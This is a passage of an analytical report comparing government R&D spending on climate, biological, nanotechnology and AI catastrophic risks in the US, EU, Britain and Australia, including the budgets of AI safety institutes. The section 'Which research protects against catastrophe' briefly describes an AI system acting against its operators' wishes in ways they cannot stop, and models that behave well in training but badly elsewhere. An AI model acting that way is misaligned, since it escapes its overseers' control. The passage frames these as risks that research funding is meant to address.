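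The five-year average is therefore usable as a rough figure, but the yearly changes are not. The Federation of American Scientists found no clear trend in the overall share, but samples of this size could miss even a doubling, so this is weak evidence that NSF's priorities stayed the same. The rise in privacy research is also doubtful because, with 60 AI grants in a year's sample, a 1 percent share is less than one average-sized grant and 6 percent is about four. The study also gives inconsistent figures for the rise, which a summary describes as going from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent.

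Sampling error doesn't account for misclassified grants. The analysts warned that their results depended heavily on individual judgments about vague categories, and an abstract may not mention every aim in the full proposal. But they published their classification of each grant, so readers who disagree can reclassify the sample, which they can't do with any of the official AI totals.

The last grants in the study date from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers who apply for money today work with very different AI systems. NSF's computer science directorate reported $342 million for AI in fiscal 2024. If the shares found in the study have not changed, roughly $34 million to $51 million of that was for trustworthy AI, including about $21 million for robustness and safety.

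The shares probably do not apply to all of NSF's AI funding, because the study sampled only computer science. The biology and geoscience directorates are more likely to use AI as a tool than to study its failures. Applying the shares to the supplement's total for NSF's AI funding would more than double the amounts above.

NSF's 2026 request would have shifted AI money from computer science toward other sciences. AI funding in computer science would have fallen by 17 percent, to $285 million, while rising from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the main geoscience programs. NSF's total AI funding would have grown slightly, but computer science, the part most likely to include safety research, would have received less. The 2027 request has the same AI total, $655.2 million. The House Science Committee notes that under that request NSF would expect to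 fund only 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. Safety researchers who rely on general grant competitions would face the same odds.

### Dedicated programs

NSF also has programs specifically for trustworthy AI. The Federation of American Scientists put their funding at around $20 million a year, about 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million NSF spends annually on all AI R&D. The share in the grant sample is much larger, at 10 to 15 percent, because it includes relevant projects funded through general programs. NSF funds climate research in the same way, without a primary-purpose climate program.

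Even the narrow count is too broad to measure work on catastrophic risk. It includes Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, a program that dealt with discrimination. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was more relevant because it funded research on how to guarantee that machine learning systems behave safely. But NSF ran that program jointly with Open Philanthropy, a private foundation that contributed to the grants, so a count of government spending should exclude the foundation's share.

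National security agencies also do relevant work, such as the National Nuclear Security Administration's assessments of AI misuse. For fiscal 2025, the White House requested $37 million for work that included these assessments, but it did not say how much was for them. If at least half was for the assessments, that amount would have exceeded the regular appropriation of the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

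### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The government set it up in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign AI.

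Published figures for the United States budget for AI safety research range from $10 million to $55 million for the same year. Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for the center, fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | That appropriation plus half of a $10 million award spread over 2025 and 2026 |
| At least $55 million | All AI research and measurement at NIST, fiscal 2026 |
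| $27 million | President's request for the center, fiscal 2027 |
| $73 million | President's request for all AI work at NIST, fiscal 2027 |

Congress first provided up to $10 million for the U.S. AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, when the overall budget of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, fell by nearly 12 percent, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. In July 2024, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced $10 million more from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for improvements to government computer systems (GSA, 2024). Representative Haley Stevens called this a one-time grant and said the institute needed steady appropriations.

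The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the same award as a loan. Its figure of about $15 million for 2026 adds half of the award to the appropriation, which had the same $10 million limit as in 2024. This is a fair estimate of what the center had available, but it overstates the continuing budget because the award runs out.

The $55 million comes from the statement that Congress attached to the 2026 appropriation. As quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding that work through the center. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, reported the entire $55 million as the center's funding, more than five times the most it could receive from the appropriation. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given the center less without breaking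 the directive.

For fiscal 2027, the president requested $27 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* describes this as a base of $11 million plus an increase of $16 million. Of the increase, $11 million is for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million is for researching and publishing evaluations. NIST would add 34 positions and publish eight testing reports in 2027 instead of four. Less than a quarter of the increase would go to salaries, and the rest would go to expenses such as research contracts, equipment and outside services.

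NIST's budget office reported a slightly higher request two months later. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the center growing from $11 million to $28 million. The figures seem to include an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million for NIST's whole AI budget.

NIST's commitments for AI also follow a different pattern from its appropriations. It received $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38.2 million that year. For 2026, it planned to commit $70.0 million, using a new appropriation of $56.0 million and money carried over. Its AI commitments would grow by 83 percent in one year, compared with 10 percent for its AI appropriations.

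Congress has not settled the 2027 amount, so the $27 million remains a request. Gates and Szakal's presentation shows that the House version would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million in total, slightly less than the president requested, but it does not show the center's share. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its statement for the commerce, justice and science bill in November 2026. Its summary says the bill supports AI research at NSF, NIST and the weather agency NOAA, but gives no amount for it. Temporary government funding expires on December 11, and negotiations were still under way, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

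In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate money for the center each year.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. About $25 million would pay for developing evaluations and standards, and $14 million for monitoring AI progress and running tests. The rest would cover outreach, expert staff, computing, contractors and support. A minimal version would cost $26 million, close to the president's request.

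The institute argues that the administration prepared its request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. This is a good reason to revisit the request. But the $84 million also covers tasks such as promoting American standards abroad and comparing American companies with Chinese ones, so it is not an estimate of the cost of preventing catastrophes.

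### Which research protects against catastrophe

An AI catastrophe could happen in two main ways. People could use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking power grids, or an AI system could act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Most categories in the official documents and the grant study cover work with broader aims than preventing either outcome.

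Fairness research is the easiest to leave out of a count of funding for preventing catastrophes. A biased hiring algorithm can harm many people, but correcting it does little to prevent either kind of catastrophe. The same is true of most privacy research. Fairness and privacy made up about half of the trustworthy AI funding in the grant sample in 2022, so counting the whole category as protection against catastrophe would roughly double the relevant amount for that year.

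Security research is more relevant to catastrophic risk when it keeps criminals from stealing a dangerous model or bypassing its safeguards than when it protects ordinary data in an AI product. NITRD's examples of core AI research include the problem of attackers exploiting "flaws in an AI system's goals", which is relevant to both misuse and loss of control. There is no published funding amount for that example.

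Robustness research is the hardest to classify. A vision system that still works in fog makes a self-driving car safer, and a company would pay for it anyway because customers want cars that work. But the underlying problem, that a model can behave well in training and badly in new conditions, is also central to the worry about losing control of advanced AI systems. A method developed for cars might help with those systems or might depend on details that don't carry over, and an abstract rarely contains enough information to tell which.

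The grant study classifies robustness as part of trustworthy AI, while the White House supplement lists it with foundational capabilities. Both choices are reasonable, because a more reliable system is safer and more useful. If the government adopted the study's categories, its reported safety spending would rise without any change in the research.

Some safety work may also increase danger by making AI more capable. Researchers began training language models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI follow human intentions, but the method also helped turn those models into popular commercial products. Critics conclude that such research can speed up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Supporters reply that developers would have found other ways to make models useful, and that a method that also makes them easier to direct is better. Budget figures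 cannot resolve this disagreement because it depends on what would have happened without the research.

CAISI also has mixed aims. Its tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats are among the federal activities most directly aimed at catastrophic misuse. But NIST says in its request that the center will also speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, and part of the new money is for promoting models that protect "free speech and American values". NIST does not break down the $27 million by aim. Much of the center's work is testing and standard-setting, which adds to knowledge about AI models but may not fit the official definition of R&D.

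A narrow count of federal spending on catastrophic AI risk would include only CAISI's roughly $15 million for 2026. Adding the estimate for robustness and safety research at NSF brings the total to about $36 million, or 0.9 percent of the $4.2 billion for AI R&D in fiscal 2025. A broad count could include CAISI's funding, all trustworthy AI research at NSF (at most $51 million by the old shares), and the whole $37 million requested for the National Nuclear Security Administration. That comes to about $103 million, or 2.5 percent. These sums mix years and stages of the budget process, so they give only an order of magnitude.

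The true total could be higher than the broad count. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, had $324 million for core AI research in fiscal 2025, more than three times the broad count, and its budget figures don't show how much of that went to safety. If a tenth of the money did, the broad count would rise by almost a third. Classified research at the intelligence agencies could add more.

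## Spending in Britain, the European Union and Australia

American agencies decide for themselves how much of a mixed program to count toward a subject. The European Union (EU) has common scales for this, but only for a few subjects, mainly climate change. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, multiplies each amount in the budget by a climate coefficient. The coefficient is 100 percent if it expects the spending to contribute significantly to climate goals, 40 percent if it expects a moderate contribution, and 0 if it expects little or none.

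### How the climate coefficients work

Suppose a research program awards three grants of €10 million each, for making steel without coal, breeding a crop that needs less fertilizer, and testing a cancer drug. If the Commission gives them coefficients of 100, 40 and 0 percent, the program's climate spending is €10 million + €4 million + €0, or €14 million.

| Count | Rule | Climate spending |
|---|---|---|
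| Narrow | The steel grant only | €10 million |
| Coefficients | All of the steel grant and 40 percent of the crop grant | €14 million |
| Broad | Both grants in full | €20 million |

The coefficients therefore give a figure between the narrow and broad counts. This is a reasonable compromise, but the 40 percent is a convention rather than a measured share. The Commission adapted the scale from labels that the OECD introduced in 1998 to show which foreign aid projects served environmental treaties. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, notes in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that the OECD did not intend the labels to produce exact amounts.

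The result also doesn't show how much of the money went to projects mainly about climate change. A program can reach 35 percent by spending 35 percent of its budget on projects with the full coefficient, or by spending 87.5 percent on projects with the 40 percent coefficient (0.875 × 0.4 = 0.35) and nothing on projects with the full one.

### The 2022 audit

The Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion on climate action from 2014 to 2020, or 20.1 percent of the budget, just above the target of 20 percent. The auditors kept the three coefficients but checked whether the evidence justified the one the Commission had chosen for each large block of spending. They concluded that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion, a third of the reported amount. The remaining €144 billion was about 13 percent of the budget.

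Rail projects show how the auditors reached such figures. The Commission counted all €15.3 billion of rail spending in the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure fund, as climate spending. The auditors agreed that trains are among the most efficient forms of transport, but noted that a railway may need from five years to several decades to offset the emissions from building it. Other EU funds counted only 40 percent of spending on similar projects. At that rate the total would be €6.1 billion, so the auditors put the overstatement at €9.2 billion.

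| Spending, 2014–2020 | Climate spending reported (€ billions) | Coefficient the auditors thought justified | Overstatement (€ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General payments to farmers | 17.5 | 0% | 17.5 |
| Payments to farms in difficult areas, such as those with natural constraints | 16.1 | 0% | 16.1 |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 0% | 11.6 |
| Environmental and climate measures on farms | 15.7 | 40% | 9.4 |
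| Rail | 15.3 | 40% | 9.2 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 40% | 4.5 |
| Electricity connections | 2.8 | 40% | 1.7 |

These seven items add up to €70 billion, of which €59 billion is farm and rural spending. Some of the original choices were hard to defend. Ten of the 17 village projects that the auditors sampled concerned local roads. For general farm payments, the Commission had applied the 40 percent coefficient to a fifth of the money because farmers could lose up to that share for breaking environmental and other rules. Actual penalties were much lower, and many farmers who broke the rules received only a warning.

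The auditors' figures are also judgments, and the auditors called the amounts indicative. Because there are only three coefficients, switching from one to another changes the total by a large sum. Someone who thought rail deserved 70 percent would have to pick 40 or 100, and the two choices differ by €9.2 billion.

Little of the €72 billion came from research. The auditors examined 24 projects in Horizon 2020, the EU's research program at the time, and found unreasonable coefficients for nine of them. The coefficients for those nine projects alone overstated the program's climate spending by about €0.3 billion, or 1 percent. Unless the auditors had picked unusually doubtful cases, the error across the whole program is probably much larger, since more than a third of the projects they examined had unreasonable coefficients. They also found ten air transport projects with similar descriptions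 and aims but different coefficients.

The auditors had made many of these criticisms before, and the Commission had already answered them. In 2016 the auditors asked it to correct the overestimates in rural spending. The Commission accepted this only in part, replying that the method had to stay stable until the end of the budget period. Yet it later applied new coefficients to the Connecting Europe Facility's past spending, which raised the fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. The Commission's argument for stability is less convincing because it did not apply it to a change that increased the total.

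It also rejected a recommendation to monitor what climate spending had achieved, because of the extra work for national governments. That is a fair concern in a budget with thousands of local projects, but it leaves the count based on what officials expected when they approved the money. The count also mostly uses planned or committed amounts, so it includes some money that was never spent.

The European Commission has since accepted part of the criticism. Its *Annual Management and Performance Report for the EU Budget* (2026) lists the lack of a common method for tracking green spending among the lessons of the current budget. The Commission has proposed a single method for 2028 to 2034. It also now separates spending to limit climate change (72 percent of climate spending from 2021 to 2025) from spending on adaptation (18 percent), a distinction it had refused to require after the auditors'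 2016 report. Most of the remaining 10 percent served both purposes.

The coefficients still do not account for harm, so an EU-funded road that increases emissions counts as zero rather than as a negative amount. France's national budget has a marker for unfavorable effects. The European Court of Auditors reported that 1.7 percent of French spending carried this marker, compared with 6.6 percent marked as favorable. Such a marker would be especially useful for biotechnology and AI, where the same budget can pay for both protective research and work that adds to the danger.

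### Horizon Europe and its missing tags

For 2021 to 2027, the Commission expects climate spending of €662 billion, or 34 percent of the budget, including the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Horizon Europe, the research programme that succeeded Horizon 2020, accounts for €32.7 billion of this, about 5 percent. Using the €662 billion total to compare research budgets would overstate EU climate research about twentyfold.

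The law that set up Horizon Europe requires it to devote at least 35 percent of its spending to climate objectives. The European Commission's *Research and innovation for climate action* gives the target as €33.4 billion, or 35 percent of the original €95.5 billion budget. From 2021 to 2024 the program allocated €17 billion to tackling climate change, and 9,224 of its projects contributed. A 2025 Commission report reproduced by EU Monitor described the program as well on track.

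The projected €32.7 billion is slightly below the target, but the program's budget has also shrunk. According to an earlier statement by the European Commission, planned funding was about €2.0 billion less than the amount set in law. That leaves €93.5 billion, 35 percent of which is €32.7 billion. This match suggests that the projection was partly based on the assumption that the program would reach 35 percent. In the same statement, the Commission said it had used the 35 percent minimum in its estimates for 2025 to 2027 because it had not yet written the work programs for those years.

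Horizon Europe would need to add about €5.2 billion a year from 2025 to 2027 to reach €32.7 billion, compared with an average of €4.3 billion in the first four years. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the Commission often finishes committing one year's money the following year. The work program for 2026 and 2027 is worth €14 billion, with at least 35 percent for climate-related projects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €14b research programme with major focus on climate, clean industry*.

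The Commission has no such coefficient for biotechnology risk, nanotechnology risk or AI safety. Its 2026 report covers climate, biodiversity, gender equality, digital technology and the United Nations' development goals. The biodiversity figure concerns species and habitats, not dangerous pathogens. Research on pandemics may count toward the development goal on health, but it would be mixed with other medical work.

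AI safety research would fall under digital technology, along with a lot of research on making AI more capable. According to EU Monitor, the digital share of Horizon Europe was 21.2 percent, with €11.7 billion invested from 2021 to 2024. The digital total for the whole EU budget also includes broadband, computer training and "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to powerful computers. The European Commission warns that programs measure their digital spending in different ways. Its report gives two amounts for digital research from 2021 to 2025, €4.7 billion in a chart and €17.5 billion in the text. Only the €4.7 billion figure fits the chart's total.

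Horizon Europe had approved 19,456 projects worth about €52.8 billion by the end of 2025, according to BayFOR's *Horizon Europe 2025*. An analyst would have to read the project descriptions to find the ones on AI safety, as the Federation of American Scientists did with National Science Foundation grants. The single method proposed for tracking spending from 2028 to 2034 would not change this, since it covers only climate, environmental and social objectives.

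### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the climate coefficients for its research budget, but it has a separate budget line for AI safety. It also had an early public campaign for research on catastrophic risks. In 2021, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a call by Ord, Mercer and colleagues for more government R&D on "extreme risks". *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer* made three requests.

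The first was for technology to detect new diseases, including a £3 million prize for making metagenomic sequencing usable in hospitals. This method reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens, so it can detect a disease that doctors didn't think to test for. The second was for more technical research on AI safety, such as how to train AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The third was for better long-term forecasting of disasters.

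The government later acted on the first two subjects. It set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and by July 2026 it had expanded its use of metagenomic sequencing for disease surveillance after a winter pilot. Its list of achievements for the year does not include a prize. Forecasting has made less visible progress. The government's new Biothreats Radar, which 14 departments and agencies use, tracks outbreaks as they happen and does not estimate the chance of future disasters.

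This order of events is weak evidence that the call had any effect. The COVID-19 pandemic had given ministers a strong reason to invest in disease detection, and ChatGPT had made AI a prominent political subject by the time the institute opened. Some of the people who wrote the call also advised on policy in other ways, so it would be hard to isolate the influence of one article.

#### AI safety

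The institute's budget is part of the R&D plans of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department describes all its figures as a guide because it may move money between years and programs (DSIT, 2025).

| DSIT's R&D plans (£ millions) | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation, the main research funder | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |
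| Met Office, the national weather service | 310 | 327 | 456 | 337 | 347 |
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

DSIT says that the institute's £60 million a year is for maintaining current operations. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26, so the institute's real budget will fall by around a sixth over the period. DSIT's overall R&D budget will grow faster than inflation.

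The institute's four-year total of £240 million is 12 percent of the £2 billion that the government set aside for its AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Much of the rest is for building AI capability, including a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit to develop Britain's own AI industry.

Not all of the institute's work concerns catastrophes. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the science secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are serious crimes, but they are not risks of mass harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic. The budget plans do not divide the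 £66 million between these subjects.

The institute also funds outside researchers through its Challenge Fund, which has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. That is enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. The subjects include protection against misuse and human oversight of AI systems that act on their own. Adding this £5 million to the £66 million could count the same money twice, because it may come from the institute's own budget.

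#### Biological security

The only official total for biological security is older and much less precise. In a press release accompanying its 2023 Biological Security Strategy, the UK government put spending at "more than £1.5 billion each year". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, said it was unclear whether this was new money. If it was mostly existing spending under a new name, the strategy may have added little to the total.

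The strategy covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, as well as antibiotic resistance and diseases of animals and plants, so the count is intentionally broad. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report, lists among the year's achievements a Chelsea Flower Show exhibit about using dogs and electronic noses to detect plant pests.

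| Spending in the 2026 implementation report | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Network of National Biosecurity Centres | £1.83 billion | Several years |
| Pandemic Preparedness Strategy | About £1 billion | Not stated |
| Health research funding that supports faster development of vaccines and treatments | £606 million | Each year |
| Health Protection Research Units | £80 million | Not stated |
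| Fund for building an engineering biology industry | £45 million | Not stated |
| Fund for filling critical gaps in biological security | £15 million | Not stated |

These amounts can't be added up to update the £1.5 billion, because they cover different periods, may overlap, and mix research with other spending. The largest item is for biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for the site at Weybridge and £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The UK government says the Weybridge money will improve the detection and control of animal diseases such as avian influenza. This could help prevent a human pandemic, since about 60 percent of known human infectious diseases can pass from animals to people, but much of the benefit will go to farming.

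The £606 million a year is the figure most likely to represent research spending. It is 40 percent of the older £1.5 billion, but the report does not say whether it was part of that total. The fund for critical gaps is closer to a narrow count, but it is far smaller. The £45 million industry fund is capability spending, although it appears in a security report.

The implementation report also warns of newer dangers, including AI-assisted weapons and mirror biology, which would use mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things. It gives no figure for research spending on either. The AI Security Institute's budget probably covers some of the work on AI-assisted weapons, so a British total for all catastrophic risks could count that work twice.

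#### Climate research

DSIT's plans contain no total for climate research. The closest figure is £1,467 million for the Met Office over the four years from 2026/27, which the UK government said was meant to keep the country "at the forefront of climate science".

That description is somewhat too generous, because the Met Office also forecasts the weather. Its budget rises by £129 million in 2027/28 to meet a contractual payment for a supercomputer, which climate scientists will presumably share with weather forecasters. The American climate research crosscut excludes such equipment.

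In another respect, £1,467 million is far too low. UK Research and Innovation will distribute £38.6 billion over the same four years, including grants for climate research at universities, but DSIT's table doesn't divide that total by subject. Britain also plans to pay £8.7 billion toward EU programs, mainly Horizon Europe, its successor and the Copernicus earth observation program. If 35 percent of Horizon Europe's money goes to climate objectives, part of the British contribution pays for climate research too. Adding British and EU spending would count this contribution twice unless it was subtracted from one of them.

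The UK government's own breakdown of research spending does not show how much goes to climate change or to catastrophic risks from technology. In a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament, the government divided its £86 billion R&D package into three categories by purpose. Curiosity-driven research receives over £14 billion through UK Research and Innovation, and government priorities receive £8 billion. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the third category as helping innovative companies grow. Climate, disease and AI safety research could each fall into any of the three.

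### Would America spend $850 million at Britain's rate?

The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute has become a common benchmark for American spending. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its AI evaluation center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if it devoted the same share of total government spending to the center as Britain does to its institute. The center had about $15 million for fiscal 2026.

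The estimate needs three numbers: the British institute's budget, total British government spending, and total American government spending. The calculation is

American equivalent = (British institute's budget ÷ British spending) × American spending.

The institute's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of the roughly £1.3 trillion that Britain's public sector spends each year. The same share of American federal spending, which is about $7 trillion a year, would be about $360 million.

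The British total includes schools, police and local services, which states and cities largely pay for in the United States. Adding their spending brings the American total to perhaps $11 trillion and raises the result.

| American spending used | Equivalent of £66 million (2025/26) | Equivalent of £60 million (2026/27 onward) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal only, about $7 trillion | $360 million | $320 million |
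| All levels of government, about $11 trillion | $560 million | $510 million |

None of these results is close to $850 million. Scaling to the federal budget would give that figure only if total British spending were about £540 billion, well under half its actual level. British government departments spend roughly £540 billion on day-to-day services, excluding state pensions, most benefits and debt interest. The Institute for Progress may have divided by a total like this and then multiplied by the whole American federal budget, which includes pensions, benefits and interest.

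The $850 million figure is therefore too high, and $320 million to $560 million is a better range. The correction does not change the institute's main point, because even the lowest figure in the table is more than 20 times what the American center had and nearly four times the $84 million that the institute recommends.

Britain and the United States probably differ less in their spending on AI safety research than in their spending on evaluation centers. The British institute funds both testing and research on ways to reduce risks, while the American government spreads similar work across the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons laboratories.

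An earlier ranking, from September 2024, had a different weakness, because it mixed funding for one year with funding for several. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* compared the amounts that governments had announced for their AI safety institutes. The United States came last of the five listed, with at most $10 million. When the center converted the amounts to yearly budgets, the United States rose to the middle of the group at best. The EU had not given a period for its funding, so the center assumed five years. Assuming two and a half years would have doubled the EU's yearly figure.

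### Australia

Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and was still setting it up in 2026. The institute will receive A$30 million over four years, an average of A$7.5 million a year, according to *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations. The article puts the British institute's funding at 16 times that of the Australian one. This is correct if it refers to the £240 million planned for the British institute over the four years from 2026/27, which is about A$480 million at two Australian dollars to the pound.

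Britain's government also spends much more than Australia's, so the difference is smaller as a share of public spending. The article puts the Australian federal budget at A$735 billion.

| Country | AI institute's yearly budget | Government spending | Institute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million | £1.3 trillion | £51 in every million |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | A$735 billion | A$10 in every million |
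| United States | $15 million | $7 trillion | $2 in every million |

By this measure Britain spends five times as much as Australia, and Australia spends nearly five times as much as the United States. The American and Australian totals leave out state governments, so a consistent comparison would put Britain further ahead.

The article calls for up to A$100 million a year, 13 times the current average. It argues that the British institute had the opportunity to test the AI model Claude Mythos, and Australia did not, because of the British institute's size. Size probably helped, but the British institute had also been working with AI companies for more than two years before the Australian one existed. More money would not immediately give Australia that experience.

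While the government was setting up the AI institute, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, was cutting climate research. The agency was set to lose two-thirds of its climate modelers, according to *Climate science under attack just when we need it most*, an August 2026 opinion article in The New Daily by the ocean researcher Matthew England and Mark Ogge of the Australia Institute, a think tank. They write that CSIRO has cut 800 jobs under the current government and will cut up to 350 more. They argue that Australia is losing its ability to model its own climate just as the United States has cut its climate science program.

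England and Ogge don't give the cost of the lost modeling work, so it can't be compared directly with the A$30 million. If a scientist costs roughly A$250,000 a year including overheads, the AI institute's average annual budget would pay for 30 people, while 350 jobs would cost A$87.5 million a year. The AI institute could therefore explain only a fraction of the savings at CSIRO.

The 350 job cuts are spread across several fields, including health and biosecurity as well as climate, the environment, agriculture and food, so they are not a simple transfer from climate change to technological risks. Australia may be reducing its capacity to study biological risks while it builds a small new institute for AI. England and Ogge add that recent increases in government funding for some areas of science have not stopped the job losses.

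## The four risks side by side

Of the governments covered so far, only the United States publishes enough to put all four risks in one table, and its least reliable figure is the broad count for AI. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that 10 to 15 percent of AI grant money from the computer science directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) went to trustworthy AI. NSF as a whole funded over $800 million of AI-related activities in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 with More to Come*. Twelve percent of $800 million is $96 million. This is an extrapolation, because the 12 percent comes from one directorate's grants from 2018 to 2022, and the $800 million also covers training workers and applying AI to social problems.

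Adding up separate budget items gives a similar figure, $103 million. The two methods overlap only in the computer science grants, so their agreement is mostly luck. The table rounds both to $100 million.

In the table, "audited" means government auditors sorted the programs, "self-reported" means agencies chose what to include, and "estimated" means an analyst worked out the amount from partial information.

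| Count | $ millions | Fiscal year and stage | Source | Basis | Share of federal R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, narrow | 632 | 2017, requested | GAO | Audited | 0.50% |
| Climate, science only | 4,221 | 2023, enacted | U.S. Global Change Research Program | Self-reported | 2.1% |
| Climate, broad | 13,153 | 2017, requested | OMB | Self-reported | Not all R&D |
| Biological, narrow | 170 | 2025, enacted | ASPR's budget lines | Estimated | 0.09% |
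| Biological, research only | 3,600 | 2025, enacted | ASPR's budget lines | Estimated | 1.9% |
| Biological, broad | 12,055 | 2022, enacted | OMB | Self-reported | Not all R&D |
| Nanotechnology, narrow (self-replicating machines) | Close to 0 | 2024 | No official figure | Estimated | Close to 0 |
| Nanotechnology, broad | 54 | 2024, actual | National Science and Technology Council | Self-reported | 0.03% |
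| AI, narrow (testing center) | 15 | 2026, enacted, plus half of an earlier award | Institute for Progress | Estimated | 0.008% |
| AI, broad | 100 | 2023 to 2026, mixed stages | Federation of American Scientists, GovCIO Media and others | Estimated | 0.05% |

Only one of the ten amounts is audited, and it is nine years old. The auditors worked from program descriptions, so even that amount depends on how agencies described their own work.

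### Working out the shares

Each share uses the federal research and development (R&D) total for the same year from NCSES. For climate science in fiscal 2023, the calculation is

4,221 ÷ 198,941 = 0.0212, or 2.1 percent.

There is no enacted R&D total for fiscal 2026 yet, so the AI shares use the preliminary total for 2025. For the testing center, this gives

15 ÷ 188,596 = 0.00008, or 0.008 percent.

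In round numbers, climate science gets about $4 billion out of $200 billion, or 2 percent, and the AI center gets about 0.01 percent.

The two OMB counts have no share because they include spending that isn't research, such as foreign aid in the climate count. Dividing the broad climate count by the R&D total for 2017 would give 10.3 percent, which could mislead someone into thinking that a tenth of federal research is about climate change.

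A subject's share of R&D spending can also change when its own funding doesn't. The president proposed only $153.7 billion for all R&D in fiscal 2026. If climate science had kept its 2023 funding under that proposal, its share would have risen to 2.7 percent. The narrower definition of development also raised shares in fiscal 2017 by lowering the R&D total. The auditors' $632 million is 0.50 percent of that year's total but would be 0.42 percent of the 2016 total.

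### Biology is close to climate

The United States spends nearly as much on biological research as on climate science, $3.6 billion compared with $4.2 billion. Broader counts of spending on the two are also similar, although the climate count is five years older and would be roughly $15 billion in 2022 prices. AI and nanotechnology receive far less than either. Whether climate change gets much more than "technological risks" therefore depends almost entirely on whether those risks include biology.

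| Climate compared with | Ratio of research counts | Ratio of narrow counts |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk | 1.2 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Nanotechnology risk | 78 to 1 | No meaningful ratio |
| AI risk | 42 to 1 | 42 to 1 |
| All three technologies together | 1.1 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

For research spending, this table uses the science-only count for climate, the research-only count for biology, and the broad counts for nanotechnology and AI. Biology accounts for 96 percent of the $3.75 billion for the three technologies. That total is close to the figure for climate science, but much of the biology money goes to natural diseases and drug-resistant infections rather than to preventing engineered pandemics.

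The biological figures also depend more on the definition than the others do. The research count is 21 times the narrow count, compared with about 7 times for both climate and AI. Knowing what a single figure covers is therefore especially important for biological risk.

### How far the climate-to-AI ratio can move

Dividing each of the three climate counts by each of the two AI counts gives six ratios. The table shows them in climate dollars per AI dollar, before and after adjusting for inflation.

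| Climate count | AI at $15 million | AI at $100 million | AI at $15 million, 2026 prices | AI at $100 million, 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, $632 million | 42 | 6 | 56 | 8 |
| Science only, $4.2 billion | 281 | 42 | 304 | 46 |
| Broad, $13.2 billion | 877 | 132 | 1,169 | 175 |

The inflation adjustment assumes that prices rose by about a third from 2017 to 2026 and by 8 percent from 2023 to 2026. It leaves the $100 million unchanged because that figure already combines amounts from recent years. The adjustment affects the oldest climate counts most, and it raises the highest ratio from nearly 900 to 1 to well over 1,000 to 1.

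The highest unadjusted ratio is almost 140 times the lowest. The broad climate count is 21 times the narrow one, and the broad AI count is nearly 7 times the narrow one. Multiplying these two factors gives the full spread, so two fairly ordinary choices of definition are enough to produce it.

#### Small changes in the AI figure

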